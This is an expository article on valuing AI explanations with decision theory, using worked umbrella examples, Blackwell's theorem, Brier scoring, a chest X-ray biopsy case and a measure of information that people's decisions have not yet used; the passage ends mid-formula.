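# Explanations that help people decide: information about the true state versus information about the AI's prediction

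## What makes information useful for a decision?

Explainable AI is a field of machine learning research that tries to help people understand the outputs of AI models. Much of it concerns decision support, in which a model makes a prediction about a case, such as a patient's chest X-ray or a loan application, and a person then decides what to do. People can't tell why a model made a prediction by looking at its millions of parameters, so developers attach an explanation and hope it will help people decide better. In experiments, explanations often have not improved people's decisions. One reason, Jessica Hullman argues in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, is that the field never properly settled what an explanation is supposed to do.

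In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to value an explanation by how much it can improve someone's expected performance on a specified decision. Applying this standard requires knowing which decision is being made, what its outcome depends on, and how well a person could do with and without the explanation.

### Three questions an explanation might answer

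A doctor looking at an X-ray and a model's prediction that disease is present might want to know why the model gave that answer, whether the answer is right, or whether the patient has the disease. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction in technical terms. The "model decision boundary" is the rule by which the model sorts cases, the "task decision boundary" is the true sorting, and "model error" covers the cases where the two disagree. The paper reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and every quantitative measure of understanding it found related to one of these three.

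Experimenters use a different measure for each question. To test whether people understand why a model answers as it does, they ask participants to predict its output on a new case, or to say how the output would change if some input changed. To test whether people can tell if the answer is right, they check whether participants follow the model when it is correct and reject its answer when it is wrong. For the last question, they score the participant's final decision against the truth.

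When there are only two possible answers and the prediction is visible, answering either the second or the third question also answers the other. A doctor who knows that a prediction of "disease" is wrong knows that the patient is healthy. With ten possible diagnoses, knowing that the prediction is wrong rules out only one of them. The first question is separate in both cases, because someone could learn to predict the model's output perfectly and still not know whether this patient is ill.

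Which of the three questions is the right one depends on the person. Chen and colleagues point out that a rejected loan applicant may care most about how the model sorts cases and where it goes wrong, since an appeal would depend on that. Doctors, judges and loan officers mainly need the truth about the case in front of them.

Some common kinds of explanation help more with these questions than others. A feature attribution scores each input's contribution to the prediction. For example, it might show a doctor which regions of the X-ray raised the risk estimate. SHAP and LIME are two feature attribution methods, and both describe the model. SHAP, which is widely used, takes the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs using a formula from game theory. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on slight variations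 of the case and reports the simple model's weights.

Explanations by example show similar past cases. Guo and colleagues use two versions: the most similar case with the same predicted label and the most similar case with a different one. If the past case is a patient, for example, and the display also gives that patient's actual diagnosis, the explanation provides information about the current patient's true condition as well as about the model's prediction.

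Written reasons are sentences in which a language model justifies an answer. They are the hardest kind of explanation to classify as information about the true state or about the AI's prediction, because one paragraph can mix an account of how the model reached its answer with facts about the patient and general medical knowledge.

According to Chen and colleagues, most existing explanations derive from the model decision boundary, so they start from what the model predicts rather than whether the prediction is correct. Stating the probability that the prediction is correct would address the second question directly. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave such statements of uncertainty out of explainable AI.

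### The parts of a decision problem

How well a decision turns out depends on a fact that the decision-maker does not yet know. Decision theorists call this fact the payoff-relevant state, or state for short. In the doctor's case, it is whether the disease is present. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, introduce the rest of the vocabulary with a simpler case, in which a person decides in the morning whether to take an umbrella. The state is whether it will rain. A payoff function scores each decision against each possible state, and theirs is as follows.

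| | Dry day | Rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | −100 |
| Take the umbrella | −50 | 0 |

Suppose that getting soaked is twice as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, and that it rains on 30% of days. The 30% is the prior, the probability of the state (here, rain) before any news about the particular day.

A person who knows nothing more has to treat every day alike. Never taking the umbrella scores 0.3 × (−100) = −30 on average, and always taking it scores 0.7 × (−50) = −35. The no-information baseline is the better of these two scores, −30.

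A signal is anything that the decision-maker observes before choosing. Clouds, a temperature reading, an AI's prediction and an explanation of that prediction are all signals. Predictions are signals about the state, and they may be wrong. Let the signal here be a forecast, either "rain" or "dry", and let "rain" come up on 80% of wet days and on 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 days, 30 are wet and 70 are dry, and the forecast splits them like this:

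| Forecast | Wet days | Dry days | Chance of rain | Total payoff, no umbrella | Total payoff, umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 24 | 14 | 63% | −2,400 | −700 |
| "Dry" | 6 | 56 | 10% | −600 | −2,800 |

The fourth column holds the posterior beliefs, the probabilities of rain once the forecast is in. They come from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of seeing this signal together with this state by the probability of seeing the signal at all:

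Pr(rain | forecast "rain") = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

After a forecast of "dry", the same calculation gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 0.10. Weighted by how often each forecast occurs, the two posteriors average to the prior of 0.30. The forecast sorts the days into a wetter group and a drier one without changing the overall chance of rain.

If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella loses 100p points on average and taking it loses 50(1 − p), so taking it is better when p is above one third. The prior of 30% is just below that threshold, so the best fixed choice was to leave the umbrella. The forecast raises the belief to 63% or lowers it to 10%, so the person does best by following it. Over the 100 days, following it loses 700 points on the days with a "rain" forecast and 600 on the others, an average payoff of −13. The best fixed choice averages −30, so the forecast is worth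 17 points a day. A perfect forecast would average 0 and be worth 30 points a day.

The general definitions follow the same steps. Write ω for the state, d for the decision, S(d, ω) for the payoff, V for the signal and v for the particular value that it takes. The rational benchmark R(V) is the expected payoff of an ideal agent who knows how signals and states are jointly distributed and makes the best use of V:

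R(V) = Σ Pr(v) × max E[S(d, ω) | v]

Read from the inside out, the formula takes the average payoff of each decision given the signal v, keeps the highest, and then averages over all the values that the signal can take. Without a signal there is only one choice to make, and the baseline is

R(∅) = max E[S(d, ω)]

The value of information is R(V) − R(∅).

Real people do not know the joint distribution of signals and states or calculate like this, but the benchmark does not require them to. Nobody who sees only the forecast can average better than the benchmark of −13, whatever their method. Comparing a person's average with the baseline and the benchmark also shows how much they gained from the forecast. A person who averages −20 with the forecast has gained 10 of the 17 points between the two, and one who averages −33 would have done better to ignore the forecast and leave the umbrella at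 home every day.

A signal that changes beliefs has no value for a decision unless it can also change the best choice. The same signal can therefore be useful for one decision and useless for another. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses only 10 points instead of 50. The threshold for taking it drops to a one in eleven chance of rain, about 9%, and the best fixed choice is now to always take it. The forecast is as accurate as before, but its value falls to zero, because even after a "dry" forecast the chance of rain is nearly 10% and taking the umbrella is still the better choice.

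*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, with these same costs, of deciding whether to salt a car park before a possible frost. The expected overnight low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 15.9%. A display of the expected temperature alone has no value for this decision because it shows the same number every night. Adding the uncertainty to the display raises the ideal agent's average payoff from about −8.0 to −5.7, by the paper's figures.

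### Scoring beliefs instead of choices

A yes-or-no choice reveals little about what a person believes. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is 35% likely or 95% likely. Experimenters therefore often ask for the probability itself, and they then need a payoff function that rewards people for reporting it honestly. A rule that penalizes the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) can reward people for overstating their certainty. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects to be off by 0.42 when reporting 30%, but by only 0.30 when reporting 0%.

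Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried about forecasters who respond to such incentives by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the distance instead. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score of a stated probability p is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. If the forecaster's real belief is q, the expected score works out to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. So honesty is the unique best policy. With a belief of 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, against 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

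A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first seeking a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with first stating the general concept clearly, in 1956. They also warn that some authors treat the score as a penalty to minimize and others as a reward to maximize.

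In Brier's own example, it rained three times in ten forecasts, the same rate as in the umbrella problem. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could do no better than to state 30% every time, which would score 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so these figures are twice what the formula above gives.) The difference between the two scores measures skill beyond the base rate, much as the value of information does.

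The Brier score can also serve directly as the payoff function. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), which studies how people detect faked videos, scores each stated probability that a video is fake as 1 minus the squared error. On that scale, the umbrella forecast would raise the rational benchmark from 0.79 to about 0.86. This gain is not comparable with the earlier 17 points, partly because the payoffs are in different units. The Brier score also rewards any movement of belief towards the truth, including movement that doesn't cross the one-third line and so doesn't change the umbrella payoff.

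The two kinds of scoring are closely related. Wu and colleagues show that any payoff function can be turned into a proper scoring rule by scoring each reported probability with the payoff of the decision that would be best if the report were true. In the umbrella problem, every report above one third scores 0 if it rains and −50 if it does not, and every report below one third scores −100 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Lying cannot help, since it can only change the decision for the worse. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 40% and 90% always score the same. The construction is useful when people cannot agree on the payoffs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use it to test whether one signal beats another across a range of proper scoring rules, so the result does not depend on a single choice of payoffs.

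### Where the approach comes from

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of information is better than another for everyone, whatever they have to decide. He used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment, or signal, is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can achieve with the first any result achievable with the second. He proved that this holds whenever the second signal could be produced by processing the first and perhaps adding noise. Economists call such a signal a garbling of the first. Blackwell could prove the converse, that the second signal must be a garbling of the first if it is never better, only for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of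 Experiments*, removed that restriction.

Suppose a neighbour passes on the umbrella forecast but reverses it one time in four. An ideal agent would put the chance of rain at 44% after hearing "rain" from the neighbour and at 19% after hearing "dry". Both figures are closer to the prior than the 63% and 10% that the original forecast supports. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that garbling a signal in this way can only pull beliefs toward the prior. The neighbour's version is worth 7.25 points instead of 17, and nothing to an ideal agent who has already read the forecast. For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the payoffs.

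Blackwell compared sources of information in the abstract, and researchers have only recently applied such comparisons to experiments with people. Wu and colleagues used the baseline and the benchmark to find the most a chart could improve participants' decisions in visualization studies. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applied the same two quantities to people who receive advice from an AI.

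Earlier studies posed their decision tasks loosely. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out, in principle, what the best decision was. Participants must know the possible states and decisions, how the experimenter will score their decisions, and enough about how signals relate to states to form a posterior belief. Researchers should then judge the decision by that information, not by luck. A participant who takes an umbrella on a 60% chance of rain has chosen well even if the day stays dry.

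They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see each flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be late, and a figure for "the model's confidence", and they lose 50 cents for each mistaken choice. The study doesn't tell them how common delays are or describe the confidence figure clearly enough for them to convert it into a chance of delay. The group that also sees explanations follows wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But even an ideal agent with the same information could not have identified the right choices, so the researchers have no standard for judging that participants relied on the model too much.

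When a decision problem is well defined, a poor score can be traced to a specific cause. In the umbrella case, a person may start from a wrong idea of how often it rains (prior loss), misread the forecast (receiver loss), revise their belief too much or too little (updating loss), or believe in a 40% chance of rain and still leave the umbrella behind (optimization loss). Each would call for a different remedy. Hullman and colleagues, who named these losses, also examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about shortcomings in human decisions, only 10 had given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. In the other 29, apparent bias may just reflect participants' different guesses about the task.

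## What can an explanation add to a prediction?

Suppose that the umbrella forecast comes from a simple model whose only input is a barometer. The model forecasts "rain" when the pressure is low or very low and "dry" when it is high. Very low pressure is a much stronger sign of rain than low pressure, but the forecast is the same for both. Over 100 days, the readings divide up like this:

| Pressure | Forecast | Wet days | Dry days | Chance of rain | Total payoff, no umbrella | Total payoff, umbrella |
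|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | "Rain" | 20 | 4 | 83% | −2,000 | −200 |
| Low | "Rain" | 4 | 10 | 29% | −400 | −500 |
| High | "Dry" | 6 | 56 | 10% | −600 | −2,800 |

Someone who sees only the forecast takes the umbrella on all 38 "rain" days and averages −13, as before. Suppose the display also gives a reason, either "because the pressure is very low" or "because the pressure is low". On the 14 days with the second reason, the chance of rain is 29%, just under the one-third threshold, so leaving the umbrella at home is better and loses 400 points over those days instead of 500. This raises the average payoff to −12, so the explanation is worth 1 point a day.

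A neighbour has the same barometer and knows how often each reading comes before rain. This neighbour already averages −12 and gains nothing from the reason. The forecast doesn't help either, because the reading determines it.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that the neighbour's situation is the general one. Write X for the features of the case, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for an explanation that some method computes from the two. Then

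R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

In words, an ideal agent who already sees the features and the prediction does exactly as well without the explanation as with it.

The proof starts from the fact that an explanation method is a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the features and the prediction can run it to produce the explanation. The three signals together are therefore a garbling of the features and the prediction. Someone who has all three can also ignore the explanation, so the features and the prediction are a garbling of the three. By Blackwell's theorem, a garbling is never worth more than the original signal, so the two sets of signals are worth the same, whatever the payoffs.

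This uses only the easier half of Blackwell's theorem, which QuantEcon justifies with an imitation argument. A person who has the original signal can always generate the processed version from it and follow whatever rule they would have used with that version, so they can do at least as well as someone who has only the processed version.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Once the features and the prediction are fixed, the explanation comes out the same whether the patient is ill or healthy, so it cannot favour either possibility:

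Pr(ω | x, ŷ, z) = Pr(ω | x, ŷ)

The neighbour who has read "very low" on the barometer puts the chance of rain at 83%. If the neighbour then hears that the forecast is "rain" because the pressure is very low, the estimate stays at 83%.

Some explanation methods involve chance. LIME, for instance, picks its variations of the case at random, so two runs can give different weights. The proof treats explanations as deterministic, but this kind of randomness would not change the result, because the random draws give no information about the patient's condition.

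A corollary applies the same argument to the prediction. If the agent sees everything that went into the model, then R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), because the prediction is also computed from the features. An ideal agent who sees the X-ray needs neither the model nor an explanation of it. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people explanations of this kind is assuming that those people don't make ideal use of the information they have.

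### What the result assumes

The proof assumes an ideal agent who sees all of the model's inputs, but many real users don't. A loan officer, for example, may get a risk score without the payment history behind it. An explanation that reveals a missing input gives such a user new information. The proof also assumes that the explanation uses only the features and the prediction. If a language model looks up a patient's earlier test results while writing its explanation, those results are an additional input that may help even an ideal agent.

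The agent also knows in advance how features, predictions and diseases are related. A junior doctor who sees a similar past case, along with the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached, can learn something about what such X-rays mean. The ideal agent learns nothing from the case because it already knows how often patients with such X-rays are ill.

Unlimited computing power is the least realistic assumption. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that classical information theory misses much of what matters to observers with limited computing power. In the classical theory, deterministic processing can't meaningfully add information. The game-playing system AlphaZero was trained without human data, using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm. Because both are short to write down, the theory implies that the trained system contains almost no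 information, even though it reached superhuman strength. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. On their account, data that looks random to one observer can look structured to another.

Similarly, an X-ray's pixels may contain all the evidence that any model could find, but no doctor can calculate the probability of disease from pixel values. A prediction or an explanation can put some of that evidence in a form that a doctor can use. Epiplexity does not measure how useful that would be, because it also counts structure that is irrelevant to the decision. The value of information is specific to a decision, but it does not account for the computation needed to use the information.

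### Two ways for an explanation to help

Hullman describes two ways an explanation can improve a decision. It can give information about the true state, for example by stating the probability that the prediction is correct. It can also help a person make better use of information they already have. For example, a doctor who sees which part of the X-ray raised the risk estimate might look there again and notice a shadow they had missed.

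Guo and colleagues quantify these routes. They begin with the most that anyone could gain from the features of the case, R(X) − R(∅), which they call the theoretic value of explanation. In the barometer problem it is −12 − (−30) = 18 points. Despite its name, this quantity depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation method. They recommend calculating it before testing any explanation on people. If it is small compared with the baseline, people have little to gain from telling one case from another, so no explanation of individual cases can help them much.

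The total then splits into two parts:

- Independent value, R(Z) − R(∅), is what an ideal agent gains from seeing the explanation and nothing else.
- Contextual value, R(X) − R(Z), is what remains to be gained from the features.

In the barometer problem, an explanation that names the reading has an independent value of 18 points and a contextual value of zero. If the display instead attached the same note, "based on air pressure", to every forecast, the note's independent value would be zero because it never varies, and all 18 points would be contextual. The note could still help someone who owns a barometer and has forgotten to look at it.

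Independent value is measured against knowing nothing about the case, so it can include information that the prediction has already supplied. Naming the barometer reading has an independent value of 18 points, but the forecast alone provides 17 of them. The value an explanation adds to a prediction is the difference between R(Ŷ, Z) and R(Ŷ), which here is the 1 point from the start of the section. Neither part accounts for what a particular person already knows, which complementary information value is meant to do.

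### Two imperfect decision-makers

An explanation that is redundant for an ideal agent can help only an imperfect one, and how it helps depends on how the agent is imperfect. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect agent.

The misinformed agent reads the features noisily, so in Blackwell's terms it decides from a garbling of them. Suppose a third neighbour looks at the barometer but confuses "low" with "very low" one time in ten. When this neighbour reads "low" and allows for the possible mistake, the chance of rain is 37%. That is above the one-third threshold, so the best choice is to take the umbrella after either reading. The average payoff falls back to −13, and the barometer read this way adds nothing to the forecast. An explanation that gives the correct reading restores the full point. Guo and colleagues argue that people who present explanations implicitly make a similar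 assumption, that users can infer the state from the explanation with less mental effort than from the raw features.

The misoptimizing agent holds correct beliefs but doesn't reliably act on them. Guo and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, under which the agent usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the two options have similar expected payoffs. On a very-low-pressure day, taking the umbrella scores 75 points more on average than leaving it behind, so mistakes should be rare. On a low-pressure day, the options are only 7 points apart, so mistakes should be common.

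This agent's beliefs about the weather are already right, so better information about it would not help. An explanation can still help by showing the agent when to let the model decide. In Guo and colleagues' example, the agent uses the explanation to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct, follows the prediction with that probability, and otherwise makes its own choice. Suppose that the agent, left alone, takes the umbrella on 80% of very-low-pressure days. The "rain" forecast is right on 83% of those days, so this method raises the figure to about 97%. If the agent takes the umbrella on 40% of low-pressure days, the method makes its choices worse by raising that to 57%, when it would do better to leave the umbrella at home, but the loss from those mistakes is small.

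This agent could compare the explanation with its own understanding of the problem to estimate whether the prediction is correct. A doctor might trust a prediction more if the highlighted region is where the disease usually appears, and less if it is a corner of the film. Some researchers think that explanations help only when they let people check the answer, and later experiments provide evidence about this claim.

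Both of these agents already know something about how features relate to the state. Guo and colleagues also consider an agent who knows nothing about how features or predictions relate to the state. This agent cannot judge whether a highlighted region is a good reason, so only an explanation that contains information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct, would help.

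### A biopsy decision with hospital data

To show how the measures work on real data, Guo and colleagues built a decision problem from MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible database of electronic health records, and MIMIC-CXR, a related collection of chest X-rays and radiology reports. A doctor must decide whether to perform an invasive biopsy. The state is whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, which the researchers inferred from two blood tests, troponin and NT-proBNP. They chose these payoffs for the demonstration:

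| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A biopsy is the better choice when the chance of disease is above 50%. Never performing one guarantees 0.5, so the baseline is at least that, and perfect knowledge of the state could add at most 0.25.

High-resolution images make the benchmark hard to calculate. No two X-rays are identical, so an "ideal agent" who had seen the whole dataset could memorize each image's diagnosis and score perfectly. The researchers avoided this by grouping similar cases into clusters. They estimated the rate of disease in each cluster on one part of the data, tested the resulting decisions on the rest, and rejected any grouping that scored noticeably worse there. They also ensured that the prediction and the explanations remained garblings of the clustered features, as the theory requires.

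The features were worth about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline. That is close to half of the most that perfect knowledge could add, so an explanation has room to help. The figure measures only the information in the clusters, and someone who noticed finer details in the images might gain more. Guo and colleagues therefore advise that studies with people show them the clustered information too. Otherwise a participant could beat a benchmark meant to be an upper limit.

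The researchers then trained a model to predict the disease from the X-rays and compared four explanations of its predictions: SHAP, LIME and the two kinds of similar case described earlier. The similar cases had higher independent value than SHAP or LIME. One likely reason is that a similar X-ray gives a good idea of what the current one looks like, while a map of important regions can look much the same for a sick patient and a healthy one. But all four scored well below 0.12, so even with the most informative explanation, a doctor would have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray.

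No doctors saw these explanations, so the example shows what the explanations contain but not how people would use them. Guo and colleagues caution that the explanation with the highest independent value may not work best in practice. The decision is also somewhat artificial, because the blood tests that define the disease here are much less invasive than a biopsy.

### Information about the prediction can be information about the state

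The display could show confidence figures instead of barometer readings. It would say "rain, 83% likely to be correct" on very-low-pressure days and "rain, 29% likely to be correct" on low-pressure days. These figures describe the forecast rather than the air pressure, but they lead to the same beliefs about rain as the readings did and are worth the same 1 point. An explanation's value, like that of any signal, depends on whether it can change the decision, not on whether it is worded as a fact about the model or about the world.

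The prediction is often the most valuable information on the screen. The barometer forecast supplies 17 of the 18 available points, so an explanation can add at most one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. If that rate held for these questions, accepting all of the AI's answers would have helped participants far more than the explanations did.

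A statement like "the AI is right 76% of the time" is the same for every case, so it has no value to an ideal agent, who already knows it, but it can help a real person a great deal. Someone who distrusts the umbrella forecast and never takes an umbrella gains the full 17 points a day if a record of past forecasts persuades them to follow it, even though the record contains nothing about today's weather. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that warning people that a model is unreliable can lead them to make better use of their own knowledge.

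How much a confidence figure helps also depends on what else the person knows. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a theoretical paper from 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that a figure can be perfectly accurate on average and still mislead a sensible user. Sensible users become more confident in an outcome when both their own judgement and the AI's figure point more strongly towards it. In some problems, the outcome is less likely in those cases, so no such user can always choose well. The two researchers call confidence figures "human-aligned" when this does not happen.

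*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups saw the same accurate probabilities, but the experimenters biased which cards two of the groups saw, to make alignment better or worse. Among participants whose first guess was the wrong bet, the share who switched to the right one was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

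Part of that gap may come from the cards, which also differed between groups. A fourth group is a cleaner test because it saw the same selection of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with AI probabilities that the experimenters had adjusted to better match people's confidence. The improvement was only about 2 percentage points.

People may also respond to details that contain no useful information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict. Half also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical specifications, as the barometer example splits a forecast into its readings. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was no evidence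 that the AI was right, but participants treated it as if it were. Seeing the separate verdicts made them accept correct advice more often (74.7% versus 69.8%) and reject wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%). The change came from the cars on which the separate verdicts agreed.

Written explanations raised accuracy in this experiment by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants became no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They mostly followed the AI more often, which helped because it was usually right. The most accurate group, which saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations, was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation gave people information about the case.

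For some decisions, the state is a fact about the model, so a description of the model's inner workings is direct evidence. Guo and colleagues describe an auditor who must decide whether a language model was trained on toxic comments. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. They then described what was active as each model processed a text, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. The three most important patterns held about 96% of the information available for the decision. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three patterns and 4 with five, so it didn't use most of that information.

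## How is information that people have not yet used measured?

The umbrella forecast is worth 17 points a day to someone who would otherwise know nothing about the day's weather, but most people have at least seen the sky. Suppose someone ignores forecasts and decides by the sky, which is dark on 90% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. Over 100 days, this person takes an umbrella on the 48 dark days, including 21 that stay dry, and leaves it at home on the 52 clear days, including 3 that turn wet. The average payoff is −13.5 points a day, almost as good as the −13 from following the forecast.

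To find out what the forecast would add, assume that it is equally reliable under dark and clear skies. It still comes up "rain" on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. On average, 100 days then divide up like this:

| Sky | Forecast | Wet days | Dry days | Chance of rain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | "Rain" | 21.6 | 4.2 | 84% | Take the umbrella |
| Dark | "Dry" | 5.4 | 16.8 | 24% | Leave it |
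| Clear | "Rain" | 2.4 | 9.8 | 20% | Leave it |
| Clear | "Dry" | 0.6 | 39.2 | 1.5% | Leave it |

Someone who uses both signals takes the umbrella only when the sky is dark and the forecast is "rain", and averages −10.5 points a day. The forecast therefore adds 3 points a day for a person who already carries an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. All of that gain comes from dark days with a "dry" forecast, when the person now leaves the umbrella at home. The rest of the forecast's 17 points duplicates what the sky already shows.

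### Treating decisions as a signal

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, an earlier title of the paper that supplied the umbrella payoffs, call this quantity agent-complementary information value, or ACIV. Write D for the decisions that a person makes and V for a new signal. Then

ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D)

R(D) is the expected payoff of an ideal agent who sees only the person's decisions and knows how they relate to the state. In the example, R(D) is −13.5 and R(D, V) is −10.5, so the ACIV of the forecast is 3. The definition averages over all values of the signal, but the gain can also be calculated for a single value, and an explanation method covered later uses the single-value version.

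R(D) can be very different from the person's own average payoff. Someone who watches the sky but gets the rule backwards, taking the umbrella on clear days and leaving it on dark ones, averages −51.5. An ideal agent who knows about the habit does the opposite and gets −13.5, so the ACIV of the forecast is still 3. The other 38 points are lost because the person misuses what they see in the sky, and a forecast is not the obvious remedy for that. Researchers have to compare the person's actual payoff with R(D) to find such losses.

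A low ACIV can mean that the signal has little to do with the state, or that the person has already used it or something equivalent. The decision-maker can also be an AI, or a person and an AI together, so ACIV can also measure what a person's decisions add to an AI's. For example, adding the sky-watcher's decisions to the forecast raises the average by 2.5 points, from −13 to −10.5.

Progress in AI models is usually measured by standard tests, which score a model's predictions on their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that when a model assists someone, the relevant measure is usually the joint value of its predictions and what that person knows. These two values can differ greatly in hospitals, because patient records partly reflect what doctors already think. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, and a model can then raise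 its risk estimate because someone ordered the test. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, warn that such a model may look accurate but be of little use before doctors suspect anything.

They cite a result for an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely studied commercial warning system. The result is given as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first evidence that doctors were planning treatment lowered it to 0.47. In a similar test, the AUC of an updated version fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that these drops do not directly measure the contribution of doctors' judgement,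 because the cut-off also changes which patients and time periods are included. ACIV is a more direct measure, but it requires a record of what the doctors had decided at the time of each prediction.

### Does used information always show up in decisions?

Guo and colleagues assume that any information people use will eventually show up in how their decisions vary, so they examine the decisions instead of asking people what they looked at or how they reasoned. For example, if someone takes an umbrella more often under a dark sky, their decisions carry information about the sky. If they notice the sky but disregard it, their decisions carry no such information, and ACIV counts the sky as unused.

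The premise is safest when people state probabilities, because a yes-or-no choice can hide information that they took into account. For example, the neighbour with the barometer takes an umbrella when the pressure is very low and leaves it when the pressure is low (a 29% chance of rain) or high (10%). The neighbour's decisions don't distinguish low days from high days, and together those days have a 13% chance of rain.

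The example can be extended with a second, weaker forecast that predicts rain on 60% of wet days and 30% of dry ones, whatever the pressure. For an ideal agent who sees only the neighbour's decisions, a "rain" forecast raises the chance of rain on a no-umbrella day from 13% to 23%. That is still below the one-third threshold, so the forecast has an ACIV of zero. But the neighbour remembers the barometer reading. On a low-pressure day, a "rain" forecast raises the chance from 29% to 44%, and taking the umbrella on those days is worth 0.9 points a day overall. ACIV therefore misses a signal that would help the neighbour. If the neighbour had reported probabilities, 29% on some days and 10% on others, the ideal agent could have told those days apart.

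### Estimating the value from past cases

In the umbrella problem the probabilities are known. Researchers studying real decisions have only a set of past cases, each with the signal, the person's decision and the state that turned out to be true. Guo and colleagues estimate ACIV from them in four steps:

1. Fit a predictor that estimates the probability of the state from the signal and the person's decision together. Fit another that uses the decision alone.
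2. For each case, work out which decision has the highest expected payoff according to each predictor.
3. Score both of these decisions against what actually happened, and subtract the score of the decision-only predictor's choice from the other.
4. Average the differences over all cases.

With enough umbrella days, the decision-only predictor would learn that it rains on 56% of the days when the sky-watcher takes an umbrella, which would support taking one every time. The other predictor would give only a 24% chance of rain when the forecast is "dry". The two predictors lead to different choices on about 22 days in 100. Leaving the umbrella gains 50 points on roughly 17 of those days and loses 100 on the other 5. The net gain is 300 points over 100 days, or 3 a day, as before.

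Any standard machine learning method can serve as the predictor. As in the biopsy example, researchers first have to simplify images and written reports. They reduce them to a few labels or numerical features, and the estimate leaves out any information they discard.

The estimate is only as good as the predictors. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the error that depends on calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the predictor's probabilities imply. If it rains on 25% of the days for which a predictor gives 30%, it is off by 0.05 on those days. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of such gaps. If payoffs range from M₁ to M₂, then

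shortfall ≤ 2 × (M₂ − M₁) × ECE

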